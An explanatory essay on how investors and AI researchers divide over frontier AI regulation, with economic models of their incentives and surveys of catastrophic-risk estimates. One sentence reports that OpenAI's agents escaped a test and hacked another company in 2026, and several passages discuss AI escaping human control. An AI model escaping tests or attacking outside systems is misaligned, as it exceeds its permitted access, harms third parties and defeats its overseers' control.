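# Investors and AI researchers: how they ally and divide over AI regulation and catastrophic risk

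## Who the investors and researchers are, and what they dispute

AI regulation means the laws and other rules for how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence. The fiercest arguments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Some of the scientists who founded the field think such systems could eventually cause mass death or escape human control, and want governments to act before that happens. Many investors who fund these systems think heavy rules would do more harm than good. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, compared the fight over his 2024 AI bill to the gang war in *West Side Story*. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) describes safety experts on one side and leading venture capitalists on the other.

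The two sides are hard to tell apart, though, because people who understand the same technology, and often share an employer, disagree about whether the law should regulate it.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is one example. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump in September 2026. He and his wife Anna had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that favours light national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, gave the same network $50 million. Some OpenAI employees objected, and Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, based on internal Slack messages, that they made Brockman retreat. The couple dropped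 a second gift of $25 million, and Brockman called the network a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

Yet Brockman does not oppose all limits. In November 2026 he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that AI companies agree on how smart their systems may become, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A day later, *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic was asking for limits too. Charlie Blaettler, whose group Guardrails Alliance formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders only pay lip service to regulation. He may be right about some of them, but a person can consistently want limits and oppose laws, and much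 of the confusion in this field comes from treating the two as the same.

### How investors differ

Nearly all the money in a venture capital fund comes from its limited partners, which are university endowments and similar institutions. The firm's general partners, who often contribute only about 1 percent, choose the start-ups, sit on their boards and help hire managers. For this the median fund pays them 2 percent of its size each year plus 20 percent of any profit, according to Carta's *Five ways that fund economics differ between large and small VC funds*. A fund is planned to last about ten years (many overrun), so the partners have to turn their stakes into cash within that time, usually by selling a company or listing it on a stock market.

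The limited partners expect venture capital to return at least 12 to 15 percent a year if the stock market returns 7 percent, according to a16z's *16 Definitions on the Economics of VC* (2016). Most start-ups never earn anything like that, so a few large successes have to make up for the rest.

A hypothetical $100 million fund that must return 12 to 15 percent a year has to grow to between $311 million and $405 million over ten years, ignoring fees and the timing of payments. Suppose it puts $5 million into each of twenty start-ups. If ten fail outright and nine only return the original stake, the fund gets back $45 million from those nineteen. To reach even the lower target, the twentieth has to return $266 million, or 53 times what the fund paid. A partner in such a fund therefore cares much more about whether one company becomes enormous than about whether the typical company survives.

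Corporate investors work differently from venture funds. Microsoft, which has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, invests its own money and faces no ten-year deadline. It can also profit without selling a share, by renting computing power to OpenAI or building OpenAI's models into its products. Its politics may also differ from a venture fund's. Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors and added that a "handful of entities" must not control the technology. Brockman differs from both kinds of investor because he is a founder who spends his personal wealth on politics, and much of his working life is tied to one company.

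Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, has donated about $170 million to AI safety out of a fortune of some $12 billion, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile. He has also invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, including Anthropic and the British laboratory DeepMind. He told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he did so to "displace money that doesn’t care". By 2023 he thought this plan had failed, but he still stands to make billions if Anthropic lists its shares.

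### Researchers, and where the groups overlap

Technical AI researchers also work for different employers. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Fei-Fei Li at Stanford are paid by universities, so they can criticise a company without risking their jobs, though many academics have had ties to industry. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, worked at Google until 2023 and has spoken more freely about AI's dangers since he left.

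Company staff can see systems that outsiders cannot, and usually receive part of their pay in shares. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief scientist when he opposed Wiener's bill. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He resigned in September 2026 with a public warning.

Nonprofit safety researchers depend on donors instead. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which helped promote the bill through an affiliated fund. His main backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so even this small group overlaps with the others.

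Dario Amodei is a researcher who co-founded Anthropic and now runs it with investors' money. Two of those investors are Tallinn and Joe Lonsdale, who founded the venture firm 8VC and co-founded the software company Palantir. Tallinn has repeatedly warned that AI could end humanity. Lonsdale says he is proud to own a small part of Anthropic, but in CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, he called what Anthropic and OpenAI are pushing "very dangerous". He fears an oligopoly that writes its own rules. This is a version of the charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates.

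Holding equity doesn't reliably predict where AI company staff stand on regulation either. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing stock-market listings that Reuters expects to rank among the largest ever, and federal requirements could cut into profits by slowing new releases. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Anthropic employees nonetheless gave $168,500 to Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wants tougher safety rules and whom Leading the Future has attacked. The donations alone don't establish whether these employees put conviction ahead of self-interest or hoped to profit from rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals.

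Some investors have technical knowledge. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and Tallinn earned a degree in theoretical physics before helping to build the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. But writing a browser is poor preparation for judging how a neural network will behave, so investors and researchers who share an engineering background can still differ greatly in relevant experience.

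### Who stands where on binding rules

A binding frontier rule requires developers of frontier models to test them or guard against catastrophe in some other way, and penalizes those who do not. Many of the clearest public positions concern Wiener's bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Goldman and Tech Brew's *California's AI safety bill has divided the tech industry* recorded who supported and opposed it. Amodei made his clearest statement later, in a June 2026 essay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the essay called for government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

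| | For binding frontier rules | Against them |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor** | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, wants power to block unsafe releases, Axios reports.<br><br>Jaan Tallinn funded groups that supported SB 1047, according to Goldman. | Joe Lonsdale of 8VC attacks the push by AI companies for stronger regulation, CNA reports.<br><br>Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z in 2024, called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture", according to Tech Brew. |
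| **Researcher** | Geoffrey Hinton asked for legislation "with real teeth", Tech Brew reports.<br><br>Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, according to Goldman. | Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, opposed SB 1047, Goldman reports.<br><br>Yann LeCun opposed it while he was Meta's chief scientist, according to Goldman. |

The investors who favour regulation are the least clear-cut examples. Amodei counts as one because his company has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, part of the Public First network that campaigns for stricter oversight, but he could equally be classed as a researcher. The evidence for Tallinn is indirect, since a donor may not share every position of the groups he funds. Neither man is a partner in an ordinary venture fund, whereas Lonsdale and Midha both made their case while at venture firms.

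Some entries would also change with the date or the proposal. In June 2024 Amodei thought that SB 1047 came too early, and that the industry should first agree on its own policies for scaling up models responsibly. Ng told Goldman that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation, but that SB 1047 wasn't one of them. He would welcome, for example, a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, which regulates a use of AI rather than the model itself.

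### Four separate disputes

The debate mixes four questions: whether catastrophic risk is real, whether to fund work on it, whether the law should require safeguards, and which level of government should act. A person's answer to one is often a poor predictor of their answer to another.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, thinks fears about AI's risks are overblown. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* reports that Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in August 2026, sees a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, and that Coxon accuses his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Tallinn put his own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at a double-digit percentage as early as 2011, according to ERR. Some people who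 acknowledge a danger still oppose new laws or build AI themselves. Lonsdale warned an audience in Austin against fear and regulation, but also told them that "safety is a real thing." Musk, who owns an AI company, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014.

Disputes over funding for safety work are mostly among people who already accept the risk. According to ERR, they disagree about whether to work inside the companies that build frontier models or to support independent research. Tallinn's friends say he believes that an investor less concerned about safety would have taken his place at Anthropic. The objection is that his money also speeds up the race he fears. Settling the argument would require knowing what Anthropic's other backers would have done without him, which nobody can observe. Opponents of a law may also favour research. Ng, for example, welcomed government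 funding for work on harmful applications while he fought SB 1047.

The third dispute is over whether limits on AI should be legally binding. Trump's accord with the technology companies is voluntary, and the limits that Altman and Brockman propose would depend on agreement between laboratories. Sacks argues that companies worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, can agree not to build it without government involvement. Brockman's positions are most consistent on this point, because he can support promises among companies and still fund candidates who oppose legislation. Hendrycks argued for legislation in 2024. He said that most companies already tested their models under a presidential order, but that a later president could withdraw the order and a law would be harder to undo.

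Supporters of legislation disagree widely about how strict it should be. Anthropic first backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which chiefly require developers to disclose how they handle risk. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei went further and proposed regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, by requiring them to pass technical tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and has public support. Prominent AI scientists signed its call for a prohibition, according to *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

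Open weights make any such duty harder to write. When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that its emergency-shutdown requirement would therefore punish open developers for models they no longer controlled. According to Tech Brew, Wiener replied that the requirement did not apply to models outside a developer's control.

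Investors and researchers also disagree about which level of government should regulate AI, and in particular about preemption, in which a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants one national approach, while Public First Action opposes preemption and Amodei has called it "too blunt". Even company heads who want regulation disagree. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan in 2026, and all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but differed on the federal government's role. The effect of preemption would depend on what Congress required in place of state laws. Developers could face more regulation than they do now if Congress required demanding tests, but the strictest American rules would disappear if it required nothing.

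Much of the money in these disputes passes through two kinds of American political organisation. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, and it must report its donors. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may do political work and generally need not disclose its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the source without naming the original donors. According to the Los Angeles Times, a super PAC in the Public First network reported receiving $50,000 from Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm.

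## Incentives and beliefs: what theory predicts

Money is the simplest explanation for why investors and researchers disagree about AI laws. A law that makes an AI company safer may also make its shares less valuable, and the two groups own very different amounts of shares. A small model can show how much disagreement this difference alone would produce. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company, rule or risk.

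### What a rule costs the people who own the company

Suppose a safety rule costs an AI company C and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by d. If the catastrophe would cost society L in total, society gains from the rule when

d × L > C

An investor who owns a share s of the company bears only that share of the cost, but also loses much less than L in a catastrophe. The investor loses the stake, which is s times the company's value V, and suffers a personal loss h, meaning the sum he or she would pay to avoid death or ruin. The investor gains from the rule when

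d × (sV + h) > sC

Suppose a rule costs a company $2 billion, and an investor owns 10 percent of the company, which is worth $100 billion. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion, and the investor would lose the $10 billion stake and another $0.1 billion personally. Society gains if the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. The investor pays $200 million of the rule's cost to protect $10.1 billion, so gains only if the rule lowers the chance by more than about 2 points, a hundred times as much. A 1-point reduction would save society an expected $100 billion for $2 billion but leave the investor worse off in expectation.

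The size of the stake hardly matters, because a smaller stake reduces the investor's cost and loss together. With 1 percent of the company instead of 10, the threshold is still 1.8 points.

Wealth outside the company matters much more. If the catastrophe would also destroy $50 billion of the investor's other holdings, the threshold falls to about 0.33 points. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, makes a similar argument about climate change. In a hypothetical example, the asset manager BlackRock, which holds shares across the whole economy, forces Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40 percent. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on its shares in the two companies but avoids $9.7 billion of climate damage to its portfolio, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

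In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2021) doubts that real investors have such strong reasons to act. Index funds own only part of the world economy, and private investors discount the distant future much more heavily than society should. Tallarita's simulations suggest that many of the large index funds with the biggest Exxon holdings would oppose climate measures that benefit society as a whole.

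In venture capital, limited partners such as university endowments come closest to Condon's diversified owner, because they hold much besides AI companies. But according to *The AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking*, an opinion piece in Institutional Investor, limited partners learn only what the general partners decide to share, and almost never ask whether anyone checked an AI company's safety practices before investing.

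Timing can matter even more than diversification. Suppose a venture investor expects to sell before the danger arrives, to a buyer who doesn't pay less because of it. The investor then risks only the personal loss of $100 million, and paying $200 million to avoid that makes no financial sense, even if the rule removes the danger entirely.

The same formula applies to researchers with equity, but their stake is much smaller. Someone with $5 million of shares in the $100 billion company bears $100,000 of the rule's cost. If the researcher's personal loss is the same $0.1 billion as the investor's, the threshold is about 0.1 percentage points. If the loss is a tenth of that, the threshold rises to about 0.7 points, still well below the investor's. For a co-founder with $5 billion of shares, the threshold is again almost 2 points, even if he or she does technical work. The model therefore predicts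 a divide between large and small shareholders rather than between investors and researchers.

| | Cost of the rule to them | Loss in a catastrophe | Smallest worthwhile fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.02 points |
| Investor with 10 percent | $200 million | $10.1 billion | 2 points |
| Investor with 10 percent and $50 billion of other holdings | $200 million | $60.1 billion | 0.33 points |
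| Investor with 10 percent who sells before the danger arrives | $200 million | $100 million | None is large enough |
| Researcher with $5 million of shares | $100,000 | $105 million | 0.1 points |
| Researcher with no shares | Nothing | $100 million | Any fall |

The last row makes researchers without shares look more disinterested than they are. A rule that requires safety tests creates jobs and funding for people who know how to run them, so a safety researcher may profit from the rule even if it does little good.

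### What could narrow or widen the gap

Opponents of regulation can accept this arithmetic but argue that C is far too small. If the rule delays new medicines or other benefits of AI, society bears that cost on top of the company's. With a total cost of about $200 billion, society's threshold would match the investor's 2 points. But $10 trillion is a low figure for a catastrophe that kills much of humanity, and a higher one would put society's threshold below the investor's again.

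Customers give AI companies some reason to invest in safety even when no law requires it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI system to other firms, which bear costs when the system is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer system, and competition among them generally raises the developer's investment in safety. But the model leaves out catastrophic risk, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that concern for its reputation might give a company more reason to prevent harm, but that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

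Competition between developers makes caution more expensive for a company that acts alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI companies probably see falling behind their rivals as a greater threat to their survival than rare, uncertain liability. If a company that adopts the $2 billion safeguards alone also loses $5 billion of its value to less careful rivals, the investor's threshold rises from 2 points to about 7. A law that binds every rival would remove most of that $5 billion loss, so an investor can reasonably refuse to slow one company down and still support a law that slows all of them. Such a law works less well if the strongest rivals are in another country.

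Liability can close only part of the gap, because a company cannot pay for more harm than it is worth. It matters most for a disaster that the company would otherwise survive, such as an attack that someone plans with its model. But if the attack caused a $10 trillion loss, a company worth $100 billion could pay at most 1 percent of it. An article in Lawfare calls this the judgment-proof problem and proposes that frontier companies jointly cover whatever one of them cannot pay, which would also give them a reason to monitor each other. Ten companies of this size could still cover only a tenth of the loss.

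*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes collecting the money earlier, and its model also shows why fear of a shared disaster may not stop a race. Two companies compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. If the leader's system proves unsafe, both companies suffer the same ruin. This shared loss therefore doesn't affect a company's choice between leading and following, which depends only on the prize and the leader's own costs.

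For example, suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and the follower receives a fifth of the prize while the leader receives the rest. Leading is then more profitable than following once the prize exceeds $18.5 billion, however severe the ruin. If the leader must also deposit $50 billion that it forfeits when the system is unsafe, the prize has to exceed $27.8 billion. The deposit works because only the leader can lose it, but this deposit wouldn't stop a company that expects to win trillions.

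### Fixed costs and size exemptions

Many venture investors own start-ups rather than large laboratories, and a rule can affect the two very differently. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million, whatever its size. That is 10 percent of the value of a $200 million start-up, but only 0.02 percent of the value of a $100 billion laboratory. Ignoring investors' personal losses from a catastrophe, the rule must lower the risk by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile for the start-up's investors, but by only 0.02 points for the laboratory's.

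An exemption for small developers removes most of this difference. Suppose the start-up is worth $200 million because it has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a $100 billion company and will otherwise be worth nothing. With the exemption, it pays the $20 million only if it succeeds. Its expected cost is therefore $40,000, or 0.02 percent of its value, the same proportion as the laboratory's.

An exemption helps a start-up less if its costs will rise as it grows. If the start-up would have to pay the $2 billion of the first example once it succeeded, its expected cost today is $4 million, or 2 percent of its value. Venture investors depend on rare successes, so they can have a financial reason to oppose a rule even if it exempts every start-up they own today.

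The best data on compliance costs cover American businesses in general rather than AI companies. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. Firms with around 500 employees had the highest share, about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms. It was also 18 percent higher than that of large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. Exemptions can protect the smallest firms, and large firms can spread fixed costs over more workers, so the burden is heaviest for mid-sized firms.

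Venture investors also have evidence that regulation can hurt young companies. After the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, early-stage venture deals in the EU fell 34 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors in particular withdrew from newer ventures and those that relied on data. But the GDPR affects ordinary businesses that handle personal data, which a rule on frontier AI need not do.

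SB 53, the transparency law that California adopted after the veto of SB 1047, shows how narrow such a rule can be. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates that a training run at that threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than most early start-ups can afford.

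Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed computing threshold will eventually include small firms, because today's frontier soon becomes ordinary. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold addresses much of this objection, since cheaper computing doesn't by itself give a start-up that much revenue.

### Regulatory capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

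A rule can also make money for a company, by keeping rivals out. If this adds G to the company's value, the investor gains when

d × (sV + h) + sG > sC

When G is larger than C, the investor should support the rule even if it does nothing for safety. In the first example, the company's value would have to rise by only 2 percent.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Industries often prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had by then let no new trunk airline into the American market since its creation in 1938.

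Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, and so faced less competition from trucks. But they also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a government would if it only wanted to protect its roads. The pattern suggests that interest groups influenced the limits, but does not show that they alone determined them.

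Stigler argued that small groups have an advantage in politics because each member has enough at stake to organise, whereas each consumer loses too little to bother. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson. In AI it applies to both sides, since the companies that might profit from strict rules and the venture firms that might profit from having none are both small groups.

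Later economists have found Stigler's claim too strong. Sam Peltzman, for instance, accepts that a regulation can improve safety and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, whose costs established companies can bear much more easily than small innovators can. So evidence that an AI rule would help Anthropic or OpenAI against smaller rivals would not show that the rule is useless.

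AI has several features that make regulatory capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and regulators who know less than the firms they oversee. Ball adds that capture doesn't require corruption, because officials who lack expertise naturally defer to the companies that have it. But Ball also observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out.

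Exemptions for small firms fit Stigler's theory better than they fit the accusation that AI rules exist to crush start-ups. Stigler noticed that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does. When the American government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest 3.8 percent. An AI rule that exempts small developers also puts its direct costs on large ones. The rule could still protect large developers from a challenger about to cross the size threshold.

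Capture theory explains why a company might want a rule, but not why people who distrust the company would want the same one. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains why they might. Its title refers to supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition. Politicians get a respectable argument from the first group and resources from the second.

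The two groups usually want different details. Yandle explains in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that a bootlegger wants the state to ban Sunday sales at legal shops, not Sunday drinking. The 1977 Clean Air Act, for example, required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to dirty eastern coal, because the requirement took away much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. Yandle therefore looks for rules that prescribe a particular technology or treat newcomers more harshly than existing firms.

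The coalition behind SB 53 may be an example of a bootleggers-and-Baptists alliance. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its supporters included AI safety groups, labour organisations and Anthropic. But a company that sincerely fears catastrophe would also join, so we can't tell from its membership whether Anthropic is motivated by that fear or by commercial gain. Most of the law's burden falls on large developers such as Anthropic, which is some evidence against a simple bootlegger explanation.

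The same theory can describe the opponents of regulation. Someone who defends open research on principle may campaign beside an investor who wants to avoid costs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that deregulation persists because it serves technology companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. If capture means any influence by special interests on what the state does, blocking a law can also be capture.

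### Beliefs, trust and selection

Two people with identical shareholdings can still disagree because each has to guess d, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is without the rule and how much of that risk the rule would remove. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent and expects the rule to remove a fifth of it would estimate d at 2 points, which is the investor's threshold. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent would oppose the rule as an investor even if it removed all of the risk. But by that estimate, such a rule would lower the risk by 0.1 points, which is five times society's threshold. On its own, doubt about the risk may therefore be a weaker argument against regulation than it seems.

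Beliefs and interests are also hard to separate. An investor with billions at stake has a motive to find optimistic arguments convincing, and a safety researcher who depends on worried donors has the opposite motive. Surveys can measure what each group believes, but surveys alone can't establish why they believe it.

Trust in government affects both d and C. Ball accepts that frontier developers need oversight but expects a central government regulator to do it badly. One of Ball's examples is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems and too little money, even though the controls often have bipartisan support. Ball also fears that professions threatened by AI would use a regulator to protect themselves, for instance by requiring a licensed human to check AI's work. Someone who expects a $2 billion rule to grow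 into a $10 billion one has a threshold of about 10 points instead of 2.

Ball would instead let private bodies certify developers that volunteer for oversight, and would protect those developers from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Developers have a financial reason to like this plan, so support for it could come from distrust or self-interest. Abiri, by contrast, thinks good regulation helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

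The professions also attract different people. A venture fund needs partners who can imagine one company in twenty becoming enormous, and people who dwell on what might go wrong are less likely to choose that work or succeed at it. People often join AI safety organisations because they are already worried. The two groups could therefore disagree even if pay had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

Selection continues after people are hired. When employees quit an AI company over safety, the colleagues who stay are less worried. The remaining employees who own shares may therefore oppose regulation because their more worried colleagues have left, rather than because they own shares. Selection may also affect whole companies. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 notes that markets that reward the first mover may reward companies for taking risks, until risk-takers make up most of the surviving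 firms.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

1. **Shareholding staff should oppose costly rules more than their colleagues do.** If self-interest matters most, opposition should rise with the value of an employee's shares, and should be much weaker for cheap rules such as disclosure. The fairest comparison is between people with similar jobs at the same company, because those who join Anthropic may already differ from those who join Meta.

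2. **Investors with wide holdings should be friendlier to regulation than those who own little besides AI.** The model gives an investor with $50 billion elsewhere a threshold one-sixth as high. If ideology or distrust of government matters more, diversification should make little difference.

3. **A size exemption should soften opposition from investors in start-ups.** This follows if they mainly fear fixed costs. If they distrust the government to keep the exemption, or expect their best companies to outgrow it, they should continue to fight the bill.

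4. **Companies that want protection should care most about the details that hurt their rivals.** A bootlegger should lose interest when legislators remove a licensing requirement or an advantage for existing models. A company that mainly fears catastrophe should continue to support a rule that costs it more than its competitors.

5. **People should change their positions when their finances change.** If incentives drive opinion, researchers who sell their shares should become more willing to accept costly rules, and researchers who become investors should become less willing. If selection explains the divide, their views should mostly predate the move and survive it. Private views matter here as well as public ones, since a person who leaves a company may only be free to say what he or she already thought.

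## Surveys of researchers, founders and investors

Testing these predictions requires knowing what researchers and investors believe, and there is much more evidence about researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about catastrophe since 2016. Nobody appears to have run a representative survey of venture capitalists on catastrophic risk or on rules for frontier models. The best substitute is a February 2017 survey of technology founders, which predates ChatGPT by almost six years.

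### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 of them and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15 percent according to its *FAQ*. It asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the most general version of this question was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers.

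In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, 68 percent of the researchers thought that AI better than humans at every task would more likely turn out well than badly. But 48 percent of these optimists saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the risk had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

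These answers predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where it finds participants.

Portfolio reports that 83 percent of the respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, since someone can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about next year's election.

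Headlines about a "10 percent" risk can refer to very different events. AI Impacts' question has no time limit. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. By far the most alarming of the three estimates is from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026).

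NDTV's figure comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that almost all 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The sample therefore consists of risk specialists rather than AI researchers in general. Only 9 of the 227 who named a type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

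Estimates are higher still among people whose careers focus on catastrophic risk. The median estimate was 25 percent by 2100 among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk who let the organisers publish their answers. But one commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their beliefs and given them memos arguing for one of the views the survey asked about.

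### Who answers, and how the wording changes the answer

A response rate of 10 percent leaves a lot of room for bias. If every researcher who ignored AI Impacts' 2024 invitation thought the risk was negligible, only about 5 percent of those invited would put it at 10 percent or more, compared with 51 percent of those who responded. This is an extreme case, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

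AI Impacts tried to make such bias less likely. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction.

The survey's best check for selection bias is to look at respondents with little interest in the subject. In 2023, those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent, so an excess of AI safety enthusiasts can't explain that figure. The check is weaker against the opposite problem, that researchers who find the subject silly may ignore emails about the future of AI.

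AI Impacts has an interest in defending its own method, but it does report who was less likely to reply. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often. They gave higher estimates of the risk, so more replies from them would have made the results more pessimistic.

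The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as who replies. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5 percent for a catastrophe from any advance in AI, but 10 percent for one caused by humans failing to control AI. The second catastrophe is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. No respondent gave both estimates, but the inconsistency suggests that the estimates are rough.

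Changing the format of the question can change the answer far more. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some participants first read the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher numbers. Both points are fair, but we can't tell from them which format gets closer to what people believe.

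Forecasts of AI's progress also differ widely between similar questions. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The date for automating every occupation, which sounds like almost the same event, was 2098.

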